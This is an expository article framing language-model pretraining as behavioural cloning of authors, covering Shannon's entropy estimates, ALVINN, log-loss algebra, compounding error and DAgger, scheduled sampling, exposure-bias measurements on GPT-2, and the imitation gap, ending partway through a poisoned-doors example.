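# Next-token prediction on human text as behavioural cloning of authors

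## How predicting the next token is imitation

A language model is a computer program that gives a probability to every possible next token in a text, where a token is a word or part of a word. Its developers first train it on a very large collection of human-written texts, adjusting it to give more probability to the token that actually came next. This procedure is called next-token prediction, and it produces a base model. Later stages, together called post-training, turn the base model into an assistant.

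Training a model to predict the next token of human text is also a way of copying the people who wrote it. In behavioural cloning, the simplest kind of imitation learning, a program learns to act by predicting a demonstrator's recorded actions, with no reward for success and no further access to the demonstrator. If the recordings are texts, the demonstrators are the authors and each token is an action that an author took. The match is mathematically exact, but it is a rougher account of writing, because authors know, want and think things they don't write down, and because a model in use has to continue from its own words.

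### Guessing the next letter

Text prediction as a measurable task goes back to Claude Shannon, the engineer who founded information theory. His 1951 paper *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* describes a game in which a person guesses an unfamiliar passage one letter at a time. After each guess, the experimenter confirms it or gives the correct letter. In one passage of 129 letters and spaces, the subject guessed 89 correctly, or 69 percent. Most of the mistakes came at the beginnings of words and syllables, where more continuations are possible.

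Shannon pointed out that a record of the mistakes alone holds as much information as the passage itself. Suppose the subject had an identical twin who would always make the same guess in the same position. The twin could repeat every right guess, take each missed letter from the record, and so recover the whole text. Good prediction therefore allows a short record, and the length of the shortest possible record, in bits per letter, is the entropy of the language. When the subject could see the preceding 100 letters, the first guess was right 80 times in 100, and Shannon put the entropy between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, compared with 4.76 bits for 27 equally likely symbols. The bounds rest on a hundred samples, and the proof of the lower bound assumes an ideal predictor, which a human subject is not. Shannon used rough calculations to argue that the lower bound held anyway.

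A single guess doesn't assign probabilities to the possible next symbols. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, replaced the guesses with bets on the next symbol at odds of 27 for 1. A gambler who divides all their money among the 27 symbols, with a fraction *b* on the one that comes up, ends the round with 27*b* times as much. Over a long text, the gambler's fortune depends on the sum of the logarithms of those fractions. The negative of their average is the log loss, which developers reduce when they train a language model.

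In *A Neural Probabilistic Language Model*, Bengio, Ducharme and colleagues (2003) trained a neural network to predict the next word on a large scale. They wrote the probability of a text as the product of each word's probability given the words before it, and trained the network to raise the logarithm of that product. Earlier models counted short runs of words, typically three, and had little evidence about combinations they hadn't encountered. The network gave each word a list of numbers, 30 to 100 in the experiments, so that words with similar roles could have similar lists. Training on a sentence about a cat walking in a bedroom then also raised the probability of a sentence about a dog running in a room. Today's models are far larger and use far more preceding text, but the product and the objective are the same.

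### Copying a driver

The other line of work began with ALVINN, a small neural network at Carnegie Mellon University that steered a converted van from a camera picture. In the 1988 paper *ALVINN*, Pomerleau trained the first version on 1,200 computer-generated road pictures, each paired with the curve that would bring the van back to the centre of the road. This version did not imitate anyone, though Pomerleau hoped the network would later learn from a human driver.

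In *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation* (1991), Pomerleau trained a network to steer a van by having a person drive it at about four miles per hour. The network took each camera picture as its input and the person's steering as the correct answer. After about five minutes of training, it could drive the same stretch of road, and parts of the road it had not seen in training, at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed.

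A competent driver stays in the middle of the road, so the recordings contained no examples of returning there after a mistake. Pomerleau created the missing examples by shifting each picture sideways in software, seven times to the left and seven to the right, and correcting the steering direction to match.

Urbančič and Bratko (1995), in *Vedenjsko kloniranje z metodami strojnega učenja*, credit the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie with proposing the method and calling it behavioural cloning. *Behavioural Cloning*, a page from the University of New South Wales, describes the method as recording a person's actions together with the situations that gave rise to them, then giving the log to a learning program. *A Framework for Behavioural Cloning* (Bain and Sammut, 2001) describes an early trial from 1992, in which three people each flew a simulated aircraft 30 times. Their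 flights produced about 90,000 recorded events, from which a program derived autopilot rules. The researchers built a separate autopilot for each pilot because people fly the same plan differently. A pilot can hold altitude with the throttle, for example, or with regular small movements of the elevators.

Developers of language models do the opposite and pool all their authors in one clone.

### The correspondence

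The conference volume that contained the first ALVINN paper also contained *Learning Sequential Structure in Simple Recurrent Networks* (Servan-Schreiber, Cleeremans and McClelland, 1988), a study of a network that predicted the next element of a sequence. *Why Exposure Bias Matters* (Arora, El Asri and colleagues, 2022) treats writing a text as a series of decisions and gives a full translation between the vocabularies of cloning and text prediction. The table compares its version with Pomerleau's van.

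| Imitation learning | The van in 1991 | A language model |
|---|---|---|
| State: the situation in which the learner acts | The current camera picture | The text so far |
| Action | A steering direction | The next token |
| Policy: a rule giving the probability of each action in each state | The network, from picture to steering | The model, from text to token probabilities |
| Transition: how an action leads to the next state | The van moves and a new picture arrives | The token joins the end of the text |
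| Demonstrator | The human driver | The author |
| Rollout: a run in which the policy acts for itself | The network drives | The model generates text |

Anyone whose writing is in the training data counts as a demonstrator, regardless of skill. A careless forum post and a textbook are both demonstrations, and their tokens carry equal weight in training unless the developers filter or reweight the data.

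Text is simpler than driving in two ways. First, the transition is certain, because adding a given token to a page always gives the same longer page, whereas the effect of turning a steering wheel also depends on speed, slope and mud. Second, the state contains everything written so far, while ALVINN worked from the present picture alone. At a fork in the road, the first ALVINN could produce two very different steering directions, one per branch, and its commands would often swing between them. A language model also reaches points where a sentence could continue in either of two ways. Once it has produced the first words of one continuation, those words are part of the state and make the rest of that continuation more likely.

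### What the loss measures

The equivalence takes only a few lines of algebra. Let *c* be some text so far and *w* a possible next token. Write o(w | c) for the proportion of cases in which authors who have written *c* continue with *w*, and p(w | c) for the probability that the model gives to *w*. The expected log loss after *c* is

−Σ o(w | c) log p(w | c),

where the sum runs over all tokens. Adding and subtracting Σ o(w | c) log o(w | c) splits it in two:

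log loss = −Σ o(w | c) log o(w | c) + Σ o(w | c) log ( o(w | c) / p(w | c) ).

The first term is the authors' entropy, which Shannon estimated for English letters. It measures how much authors vary in what they write after the same beginning, and it does not depend on the model. The second is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from authors to model, which is zero when the model's probabilities equal the authors' proportions and positive otherwise. Training can lower only the second term, so at the minimum the model's probabilities match the authors' proportions.

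Behavioural cloning has a loss of its own. It takes the states that the demonstrator visited, charges the learner a cost in each for departing from the demonstrator, and adds up the costs over the run. The standard way to train a language model has the same shape. It goes by the name of teacher forcing, because every prediction starts from the true preceding text and never from the model's own output. Arora and colleagues show that if the cost in each state is the expected value of −log p(w | c), the two losses are identical. For their analysis they prefer the KL divergence as the cost, since the demonstrator then has a cost of zero when compared with itself. With that choice,

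teacher-forcing loss = behavioural-cloning loss + the authors' entropy, summed over the steps.

The last term is a constant, so whatever model minimises one loss also minimises the other.

The result depends on the choice of loss function. Other clones were trained differently. Pomerleau trained a network to produce a smooth hill of activity centred on the driver's steering direction, and Bain and Sammut describe decision trees. All of these are behavioural cloning because the training examples come from states the demonstrator reached. When a model generates text, the states it reaches depend on its own earlier output. This mismatch with training is called exposure bias, and Arora and colleagues drew the parallel with imitation learning to borrow its bounds on how errors build up.

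### Nine authors in ten

Suppose that a great many authors reach the words "The capital of Australia is", that 90 percent of them continue with "Canberra", and that the other 10 percent write "Sydney". Treat each name as a single token. The best possible clone gives probability 0.9 to Canberra and 0.1 to Sydney, and its expected loss is

−0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 = 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

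All of this is the authors' entropy, and no amount of data or computing power can reduce it while the model sees only these five words. If the model draws its next token according to its probabilities, it writes Sydney one time in ten. A model closer to the truth does worse on the training objective:

| Probability given to Canberra | Log loss in bits | Excess over the best clone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.531 |
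| 0.9 | 0.469 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.677 | 0.208 |
| 0.999 | 0.998 | 0.529 |

If nine in ten authors write that Australia's capital is Canberra and one in ten writes Sydney, a model that puts 99.9 percent on Canberra and the rest on Sydney has almost as high an average log loss as one that puts 50 percent on each. This is because its loss is nearly ten bits whenever the author writes Sydney. An answer's truth affects the loss only through how often authors write it.

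The best clone need not resemble any single author either. Perhaps nine of every ten authors always get this right and the tenth always gets it wrong. None of them is a person who errs at random one time in ten, and yet that is how the clone behaves. In general the target is a mixture,

o(w | c) = Σ P(a | c) o(w | c, a),

where *a* runs over authors and P(a | c) is the probability that author *a* is the one who wrote the text so far. The weights change with the text. If the sentence stands in a gazetteer whose other entries are all correct, careful authors gain weight and the proportion for Canberra rises towards one. If the same page has already placed the national parliament beside the Sydney Opera House, it falls. A model with the right mixture can therefore write like a geographer on one page and like a confused tourist on the next, and both count as accurate imitation.

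A network learned such proportions in a small experiment by Elman (1990). He trained it to predict the next word in 10,000 artificial sentences, each two or three words long, built from a vocabulary of 29 words. Its error was 0.88 when measured against the words that actually came next, compared with 1.0 for a network that outputs nothing. Measured against the frequencies of all the words that could have come next, its error was only 0.053. The network had come close to these frequencies even though its training targets were single words. Elman used a toy language, tested on the training sentences and measured squared error rather than log loss, but the same proportions are the best prediction under both measures.

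Bain and Sammut report a "clean-up effect" in some early clones, where pruning the decision trees removed many of the pilots' inconsistent actions and the resulting autopilot flew very smoothly. Training with log loss includes no such pruning, and a model that matches its authors also matches their error rate. A user can change this after training by lowering the temperature, a sampling setting that makes the model always pick the most likely token when it is near zero. In the example, the model would then write Canberra every time, but it would write Sydney every time if 60 percent of the authors had believed the capital was Sydney.

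### What authors have and the model lacks

Imitation is most straightforward when the demonstrator and learner face the same problem with the same information, aims and abilities. Definitions of imitation learning tend to make this symmetry assumption without stating it. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era*, a survey by Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis (2025), uses a definition in which the expert has a policy that maps states of the environment to actions, and the learner approximates that map from recorded behaviour. The expert's choice depends only on the state, so a learner that can observe the full state has all the information the choice depended on.

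Human demonstrators fit the assumption poorly from the start. Bain and Sammut wanted to pair each movement of the controls with whatever had prompted it, but concluded that they could not know what that was, because pilots react with a delay and also prepare for where the aircraft is about to be. They settled for an estimate, pairing each action with the simulator's state a little earlier.

Authors depart much further from the assumption. A chemist who reports a melting point has measured it, and the words before the number don't contain it. Someone who writes in a letter that it has started to snow has looked out of the window. Authors' intentions matter too. A crime novelist may have chosen the murderer before writing the first chapter, and an advertiser wants to sell something that the reader may not need. A mathematician can spend a month between two lines of a proof, and the page doesn't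 show the delay. Authors also revise, and they often write the opening paragraph of an essay last.

The formula for the mixture can include what authors know, see around them and intend. Let *u* stand for whatever the author had that isn't on the page. The author chose the next token from o(w | c, u), but the corpus records only *c* and *w*, so a clone can recover at most the average over *u*, given the text so far. The chemist's *u* fixes the digits of the melting point, but the clone doesn't have *u*, so the best it can do is spread its probability over several possible numbers. The "authors' entropy" in the decomposition is therefore the uncertainty of a reader who has only the preceding text, and the author may have had none. The same is true of Shannon's measurements, because the subject was guessing a stranger's passage. A clone that draws a token from the average will produce a melting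 point in the right format without having measured anything. Researchers have studied the consequences of this kind of hidden knowledge since 2020.

A finished text does not preserve the order or pace in which its author worked. The algebra still holds, because in any collection of finished texts, each possible next token follows a given beginning in a definite proportion of cases, however the texts were produced. But the demonstrator in the equations is then an imaginary writer who works strictly from left to right, never deletes a word, and still produces finished texts in the same proportions as people who had notes, drafts and second thoughts. Researchers have disputed since 2022 whether imitating that writer takes more ability than being any of the real ones.

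### Which models the description fits

Behavioural cloning describes base models best, since their only training is next-token prediction on a corpus. It also describes one common form of post-training, in which developers collect examples of good replies and continue training with the same loss. The demonstrators are then whoever wrote the examples, a narrower mixture than in the original corpus.

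The comparison with behavioural cloning stops fitting when training uses rewards. In reinforcement learning, the model produces its own answer, a person or program scores it, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis contrast this long process of trial and reward with direct supervision from recorded demonstrations. Under a reward, the answer "Sydney" can score zero however many authors wrote it, and an answer that no author wrote can score well. Most assistants have been trained both ways. The proportion of authors who wrote each answer determines the target for next-token prediction. A result about behavioural cloning needs further argument before it applies to a model also trained with rewards.

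## Compounding errors and exposure bias, 2010 to 2022

A clone of a driver who always kept to the middle of the road has no examples of how to steer from anywhere else. If it drifts a little, it can steer badly and drift further. This is compounding error, in which one mistake leads to situations where further mistakes are more likely. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, showed that the total error can grow with the square of the horizon T, which is the number of steps. For a language model, T is the number of tokens it generates.

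### Where the square comes from

Suppose that the demonstrator always takes the same action in the same state, and that each step of a run receives a penalty between 0 and 1. Let ε be the clone's error rate, the proportion of states the demonstrator visits in which the clone would act differently. Developers can estimate ε from recordings alone.

Until its first mistake, the clone passes through the same states as the demonstrator and pays the same costs. The chance that it has made a mistake by any given step is no more than its chances of error at all T steps added together, which come to Tε. After a mistake, each step can cost at most 1 more than the demonstrator would have paid. The expected extra cost of any one step is therefore at most Tε, and there are T steps:

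extra cost ≤ T × Tε = T²ε.

One factor of T is the number of steps at which the first mistake can happen, and the other is the number of later steps it can affect. The proof uses the worst case for every step after the first mistake, because ε is measured only on states that the demonstrator reached. By contrast, when a program sorts photographs, a mistake on one has no effect on the next, so the program makes Tε mistakes on average in T photographs.

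### One mistake in a thousand tokens

Take ε = 0.001 and T = 500, about a page of text. Rajaraman, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning*, write out the sum for a learner that never gets back on track. It makes its first mistake at step t with probability ε(1 − ε)^(t−1), and then loses that step and all the later ones, T − t + 1 in total. The expected number of wrong steps is

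Σ (T − t + 1) ε(1 − ε)^(t−1) = T − (1 − ε)(1 − (1 − ε)^T)/ε = 500 − 393.2 = 106.8.

About 61 percent of these runs contain no mistake, and the other 39 percent average 271 wrong steps each. If every mistake stayed isolated, the expected number of wrong steps would be Tε, or 0.5. The same error rate on recorded data can therefore lead to expected numbers of wrong steps that differ by a factor of more than 200. The table extends the calculation to other lengths and adds a middle case, in which the clone recovers from a mistake within 20 steps.

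| Steps | Wrong steps if mistakes stay isolated | If each mistake costs at most 20 steps | If the clone never recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.1 | at most 2 | 4.9 |
| 500 | 0.5 | at most 10 | 107 |
| 1,000 | 1 | at most 20 | 368 |
| 5,000 | 5 | at most 100 | 4,008 |

Both extremes occur in writing. A misspelt word usually has no effect on the next sentence, but a minus sign lost in the second line of a calculation can make every later line wrong. Doubling the length from 500 to 1,000 steps doubles the damage in the first two cases and more than triples it in the last.

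Could a real problem be as bad as the bound allows? Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example about predicting sequences that Kääriäinen had given in 2006. The learner in it predicts each symbol from the correct previous symbol, with error rate ε. When it has to use its own previous output instead, it makes on average

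T/2 − (1 − (1 − 2ε)^(T+1))/(4ε) + 1/2

mistakes, or about 92 in 500 steps when ε is 0.001. The formula fits a string of zeros and ones in which each symbol is determined by the one before. One slip then turns every later symbol into its opposite, until a second slip happens to turn them back.

Ross and Bagnell's own example shows that some policy with error rate ε can do this badly, but Rajaraman and colleagues pointed out that a clone that had seen even one demonstration of that task would copy it perfectly. They then proved the stronger result that every learning method, given N demonstrations and S possible states, falls short of the demonstrator by an amount of order ST²/N on some task. These hard tasks contain states that the learner has never seen, where it can only act arbitrarily.

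This proof treats each state as a separate entry in a table, so experience of one state gives no information about another. If every 500-token text counts as a state, S is so large that the result puts no useful limit on a language model. A language model can predict unfamiliar text only because it treats similar texts alike, and the proof gives no estimate of how well that works after a mistake.

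### Asking the demonstrator again

Ross and colleagues gave a condition under which the square disappears. Suppose that the clone takes one wrong action and the demonstrator then takes over for the rest of the run. Let u be the most that this one action can add to the total cost. If the clone's error rate is ε in the states that the clone itself reaches, then

extra cost ≤ uTε.

If a driver can bring a drifting van back within a few seconds, u is small and the cost grows only in proportion to T. If the van has gone over a cliff, u can be as large as T, and the cost can again grow with the square of T.

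To get a low error rate in its own states, a clone has to train on them. Ross and colleagues proposed a procedure for this and called it DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation:

1. The demonstrator performs the task, and a program records each state together with the action that the demonstrator took.
2. The developers train a policy on these records.
3. The policy performs the task, and the program records the states that it reaches, including those that follow its mistakes.
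4. The demonstrator goes through these states and gives the right action for each.
5. The developers add the new pairs to all the earlier ones, train a new policy on the whole collection, and return to step 3.

After a set number of rounds, they keep the policy that does best on a validation test. They can also let the demonstrator take some actions in the early rounds, because a poor first policy may fill the records with states that a better one would never reach. Ross and colleagues proved that, with enough rounds, DAgger finds a policy whose extra cost is at most about uTε plus a constant, where ε is the error rate of the best single policy on all the states collected.

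One test of DAgger used a kart-racing game whose track floats in space, so a kart can fall off the edge. A person supplied the steering, and each round added one lap, or about 1,000 examples. A clone trained only on the person's laps did not improve with more of them, since the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart no longer fell off. Another test used *Super Mario Bros.*, with a planning program as the demonstrator. The ordinary clone often got stuck against an obstacle, because the planner always jumped from a distance and its records contained no example of a character standing right beside a wall. DAgger added the clone's own stuck positions to the data, and the clone learned to get out of them.

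Their last test is closer to language. The program read about 6,600 handwritten words one letter at a time, using its guess for each letter as a clue to the next. Reading each letter by itself gave 82 percent accuracy. Training with the correct previous letter as the clue, which is teacher forcing, raised this to 83.6 percent, and DAgger raised it to 85.5 percent. The gains were small, and earlier mistakes could affect only one part of the input, the guess for the previous letter.

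Rajaraman and colleagues later showed that access to the demonstrator doesn't help in the worst case. Their lower bound of order ST²/N holds even for a learner that can query the demonstrator during training.

### Why authors cannot relabel a draft

In the handwriting test, step 4 took no extra work because the picture of a letter determines the right answer, whatever the program guessed for earlier letters. But the next token of an essay depends on all the words before it, and if a model wrote those words, the corpus doesn't contain a right answer for what comes next.

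Suppose a model drafts a biography and gives its subject two different birthplaces in the first paragraph. Applying DAgger would require asking an author which token they would write next. Most authors in a training corpus are out of reach, and none of them wrote this paragraph. A sensible author would delete it, but they could only add a token at the end. One answer would also not be enough, because the model's target is the proportion of many authors who would choose each possible next token, and one answer is a single sample from that distribution.

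The amount of labelling would be another obstacle. A round of 20,000 drafts with 462 new tokens each would need 9.24 million answers. At ten seconds per answer, that is more than 25,000 hours of work. The next round would need fresh answers because the new model would write different drafts.

### Training on the model's own words

One way around the missing answers is to reuse the answers the authors have already given. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) describes a 2015 method called Data as Demonstrator, which applied DAgger's growing dataset to predictions many steps ahead. *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues, 2015) proposed a related method for text.

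At each position of a training text, scheduled sampling gives the model the author's token as the latest token in its context with probability q, and otherwise a token that the model has just generated. In both cases, the target is the next token that the author wrote. Training begins with q = 1, which is ordinary teacher forcing, and q then falls according to a chosen schedule. The model's own tokens must be introduced gradually because an untrained model's tokens are close to random.

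Bengio and colleagues tested the method on captioning photographs, using 75,000 training images. They scored the captions with BLEU-4, which measures overlap with human captions in runs of up to four words.

| Previous token shown during training | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|
| Always the author's | 28.8 |
| A scheduled mixture of the author's and the model's | 30.6 |
| A scheduled mixture of the author's and random words | 29.2 |
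| Always the model's | 11.2 |

Random words raised the score by 0.4 points, compared with 1.8 for scheduled sampling, so part of the benefit came from disturbing the input in any way at all. Bengio and colleagues used scheduled sampling in the system that won the 2015 MSCOCO captioning challenge. The method also improved a model that works out the grammatical structure of sentences, raising its F1 score from 86.5 to 88.1. That model had only 40,000 training examples, and they could not tell whether the method had reduced the mismatch between training and use or had merely stopped the model from memorising.

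Huszár (2015), in *How (not) to Train your Generative Model*, objected that scheduled sampling optimises the wrong objective. His argument uses texts of two tokens. Suppose half the texts in a corpus read "Paris France" and the other half read "Rome Italy". Scheduled sampling randomly replaces some of the author's tokens with the model's own, so an author's "Paris" may become "Rome". The target for the next token is still "France", so this example trains the model to write "Rome France".

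The size of the effect is easy to work out. With q = 0.5, half of the occasions on which the model sees "Rome" come from real texts, and the target is always "Italy". On the other half, "Rome" is the model's own draw and has no connection with what the author wrote next, so the target is "Italy" half the time and "France" half the time. The lowest loss belongs to a model that follows "Rome" with "Italy" with probability

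0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75,

and with "France" otherwise. As q falls towards zero, the probability of each country falls towards one half. Huszár concluded that the method pushes a model towards learning which tokens are common at each position, without regard to the words before them. In statistical terms it is inconsistent, because even unlimited data and a perfectly flexible model would not lead it to the authors' distribution.

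Huszár speculated that the inconsistent method won a competition because its developers stopped training at a better model, long before reaching the faulty optimum. That explanation fits the caption results, where mixing in some of the model's own tokens helped but using them constantly ruined the captions, though neither paper tests it directly.

*Parallel Scheduled Sampling* (2019) accepts that scheduled sampling improved several kinds of generation, but notes the practical drawback that it has to run one token at a time. Teacher forcing has every context ready in advance because the authors have already written the text. With scheduled sampling, the program can't form a context until the model has generated the tokens that go into it. *Language Model Evaluation in Open-ended Text Generation* (2021) reports a 2017 finding that the training signal did not distinguish a local error from one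 that spreads.

### A perfect clone has no exposure bias

Teacher forcing has the property that scheduled sampling lacks, since its loss is lowest when the model's probabilities equal the authors' proportions. Suppose that a model has reached this minimum exactly, for every beginning that an author might write. It draws its first token from the authors' distribution. It then draws the second from the authors' distribution given the first, so each pair of tokens appears as often as authors write it. The same reasoning covers the third token and every later one:

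p(w₁, w₂, …) = o(w₁) × o(w₂ | w₁) × o(w₃ | w₁, w₂) × … = o(w₁, w₂, …).

The whole texts the model generates therefore have exactly the same distribution as the authors' texts. The contexts it writes for itself are distributed like the ones in training, so there is no exposure bias. It doesn't matter how the model would continue a text that no author would write, because it never produces such a text.

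In the example with two cities, a perfect model begins with "Rome" half the time and always follows it with "Italy". It has never been trained on its own output, and such training would not improve it.

The argument requires an exact fit, an opening text that the authors could have written, and a model that samples each token from its unaltered probabilities. Always picking the most likely token breaks the last condition. Even when all three conditions hold, only compounding errors disappear. If one in ten authors who name Australia's capital write "Sydney", a perfect clone of them also writes it one time in ten. Since 2021, researchers have studied other errors that survive a perfect fit, in models that treat their own statements as evidence.

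What happens when the fit is close but not exact? *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) gives a bound for demonstrators who don't always act the same way, with the KL divergence as the measure of error. If ε is now the average divergence between demonstrator and clone in the demonstrator's states, the clone's shortfall in total reward is at most

2√2 · R · √ε / (1 − γ)²,

where R is the largest reward for a single step. The number γ lies between 0 and 1 and reduces the weight of later steps, so that 1/(1 − γ) acts as the effective horizon. The shortfall is zero when ε is zero, as the argument about the perfect clone requires. For any fixed ε above zero, however, the bound again grows with the square of the horizon. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, later found conditions under which cloning with log loss avoids that growth.

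Huszár drew a different lesson from the same facts. On his account, strange output starts with the loss function, even before the model has any strange context to continue from. Real models don't fit perfectly, and the choice of loss determines how they fall short. Log loss heavily penalises giving a tiny probability to something an author wrote, but only lightly penalises spreading a little probability over texts that nobody would write. A model that is too simple to match its authors therefore covers everything they do, but sometimes produces nonsense. Huszár preferred the KL divergence taken in the opposite direction, from model to authors, which penalises nonsense heavily and tolerates a lack of variety. Both versions are lowest at a perfect fit, but the second is much harder to use because it depends on how likely the authors were to write whatever the model has just produced, which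 nobody knows.

### Rewards for whole texts

*Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (Ranzato et al., 2016) defined exposure bias informally and proposed reinforcement learning on whole sequences as the remedy. The model then trains on contexts it generated itself, and no author has to supply the continuations that DAgger would need.

These methods train a model to improve a score for its finished output instead of matching the proportions in authors' writing, which makes the results hard to interpret. If the model then translates better, the reason may be that it has practised on its own output, or that its training rewards the quality that evaluators measure. Arora and colleagues reviewed this work, including a 2016 approach to translation by Shen and colleagues, and found no direct evidence that the gains came from less exposure bias.

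Interest in the question revived when larger models wrote fluent text that sometimes fell into loops. Holtzman and colleagues called this degeneration in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2019), one of several papers that proposed better decoding methods, which are rules for choosing each token from the model's probabilities. Greedy decoding takes the most likely token every time. Beam search keeps several candidate continuations and prefers the one with the highest overall probability. Sampling draws a token at random according to the probabilities, sometimes after removing the least likely tokens.

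Arora and colleagues give an example of a loop. They prompted GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, with the start of a passage about a naval blockade in the American Civil War. Under greedy decoding, the model wrote that the British and the Americans had broken the blockade on 23 December, then repeated that sentence until the excerpt ended.

Arora and colleagues list Holtzman's paper among those that attributed this behaviour to the mismatch between training and generation. A second possible cause follows from the argument about the perfect clone. Authors regularly write tokens other than the most likely one, and a text made only of the most likely tokens may be one that no author would write. Greedy decoding could therefore produce odd text even from a model with no exposure bias, so a loop is weak evidence for compounding error unless the model also loops under plain sampling.

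### The dispute over its importance

By 2019, researchers disagreed about whether exposure bias mattered in practice. Arora and colleagues report that two studies that year confirmed the effect, one by Xu and colleagues and one on machine translation by Zhang and colleagues. *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Neural Language Generation* (He et al., 2019) came to the opposite conclusion, finding that language models could recover from their own mistakes, which cancelled the effect.

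In the earlier bound, self-recovery accounts for the difference between 0.5 wrong steps and 107. If a model writes a clumsy sentence but returns to ordinary prose in the next, the damage grows only in proportion to length. Such recovery is plausible for grammar and style, since the corpus contains many clumsy sentences followed by good ones. It is less clear that a model would recover from a false statement early in an argument, because consistent authors build on what they have already written. Researchers could use a measure of average text quality to detect good recovery in grammar and style, yet learn little about recovery from false statements.

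*On Exposure Bias, Hallucination and Domain Shift in Neural Machine Translation* (Wang and Sennrich, 2020) connected exposure bias with hallucination, which in translation means fluent output that has little to do with the source sentence. Wang and Sennrich studied this connection under domain shift, where a system translates a different kind of text from the one it trained on and recovery should be harder.

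The two findings are compatible. A model's error rate is lowest on text like its training text, so the difference between its own contexts and human ones may be too small to notice there. An unfamiliar subject raises the error rate and makes the output more likely to drift away from anything in the training text. Arora and colleagues considered the evidence for the link weak, however, because Wang and Sennrich had not formally defined exposure bias or tied the fall in performance directly to it. They similarly criticised the studies by Xu, Zhang and He, which all relied on Ranzato's informal description.

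### Measuring the build-up in GPT-2

Arora and colleagues wanted a definition that would let them measure how error grows. They used the smallest GPT-2, with 117 million parameters, and 20,000 passages from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. They prompted the model with the first 50 tokens of each passage, and it continued until the text was 512 tokens long or the model ended it.

The researchers then compared two averages of the per-token KL divergence between authors and model, the first when humans had written the preceding text and the second when GPT-2 had. The authors' true probabilities are unknown, so the researchers used those of a second GPT-2 instead, which they had trained further on WikiText-103 and called the oracle. The two averages would be equal if errors did not accumulate. The excess error is the percentage by which the second average exceeds the first.

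The excess grew roughly in proportion to the length of the text, so total error grew faster than length. Arora and colleagues described this growth as near-quadratic, but the excess itself was modest. With greedy decoding it was 61 percent, so total error was about 1.6 times what it would have been without accumulation. For a completion of 462 tokens, the worst case under the quadratic bound would be 462 times. GPT-2 was therefore far closer to making isolated mistakes than to never recovering from one, which is consistent with some of the self-recovery that He and colleagues reported.

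The bound applies only loosely to this setting. Ross and Bagnell assumed that the loss at each step is at most 1, but the KL divergence has no upper limit, so a single very bad context could in principle raise the total above T²ε. A model's own contexts are also not guaranteed to be harder for it than human ones.

Perplexity, the standard test of a language model, did not detect the accumulation. It is the log loss on human-written text converted into a number of equally likely choices. Across text lengths, the logarithm of perplexity had a correlation of 0.9997 with GPT-2's average error after human text, as expected, because in theory the two differ only by a constant. Its correlation with the average error after GPT-2's own text was only 0.40. Perplexity alone would therefore have shown a developer how well the model predicted human authors, but much less about how the model's own text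 would develop.

The excess also depended heavily on the decoding method, although the model was the same throughout.

| Decoding method | Excess error | Repetition of four-token runs | Different tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 61% | 0.90 | 7,833 |
| Beam search, 5 candidates | 70% | 0.81 | 10,966 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 | 23,729 |
| Sampling at temperature 1.2 | 25% | 0.16 | 25,225 |
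| Sampling from the 100 likeliest tokens | 35% | 0.17 | 26,251 |
| Sampling from the likeliest 94% of probability | 49% | 0.22 | 22,582 |
| Human text | – | 0.03 | 28,739 |

A caption in the same paper puts the excess for greedy decoding at over 70 percent, which doesn't match the paper's table. Either way, the two methods that search for likely text had the highest excess and by far the most repetition. Arora and colleagues reasoned that, since decoding doesn't change the model's error after human text, the improvement under sampling must be closely linked to errors accumulating less. The correlation is real, but decoding also affects repetition directly. Always choosing the most likely token favours common words and repeating loops, and this alone could account for much of the difference.

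Sampling at temperature 1.2 gave the lowest excess, even though it makes the output more random than the distribution the model learned. That temperature would distort the output of a perfect clone, so the result suggests that GPT-2 was some way from a perfect fit. Arora and colleagues judged this text the most coherent, but their sample includes a false account of General Grant's arrest at the "Battle of Camp Amish".

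The weakest part of the experiment is the oracle. It was another GPT-2, so the study measured how far one model drifted from a version of the same model better fitted to Wikipedia. Part of the "error" may be GPT-2 departing from an encyclopaedic style. The prompts also came from the training portion of the corpus, which the oracle had probably already seen. Most importantly, the oracle had learned from human text by teacher forcing, like the model it was used to evaluate. Its training included few examples like a paragraph that repeats one sentence six times, so its probabilities after such a paragraph are a guess about what authors would do. If the oracle would also continue the loop, the measured error is too low, and if it reacts in some other strange way, the error may be too high. To find out which, the researchers would have needed real authors to continue GPT-2's drafts. DAgger was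 infeasible because it requires the same labels.

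## Copying authors who know what the model does not, from 2020

A clone that fits its demonstrator exactly has no compounding errors, but it can still do badly if the demonstrator acted on information that the clone lacks. The performance lost in this way is the imitation gap. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) introduced the term for the difference in behaviour between demonstrator and clone, and showed how much that difference can harm performance.

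### Poisoned doors

Their main example is a game with N doors, where N is at least three. The first door opens only with a code, which never changes, and gives a reward of 1. The other doors open without a code. One of them, picked at random each round, gives a reward of 2, and the rest give −2. A player who can't tell which door gives 2 does best to learn the code and open the first door every time.

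The demonstrator knows where the prize is, goes straight to it and earns 2. Over many rounds, the recordings show each of the N − 1 free doors equally often, with nothing beforehand to distinguish one round from another. The clone therefore learns to open a free door at random, and its average pay is

(2 − 2(N − 2)) / (N − 1) = −2(N − 3)/(N − 1).

| Doors | Demonstrator | Entering the code | Clone |
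|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 2 | 1 | −0.67 |
| 10 | 2 | 1 | −1.56 |
| 101 | 2 | 1 | −1.96 |

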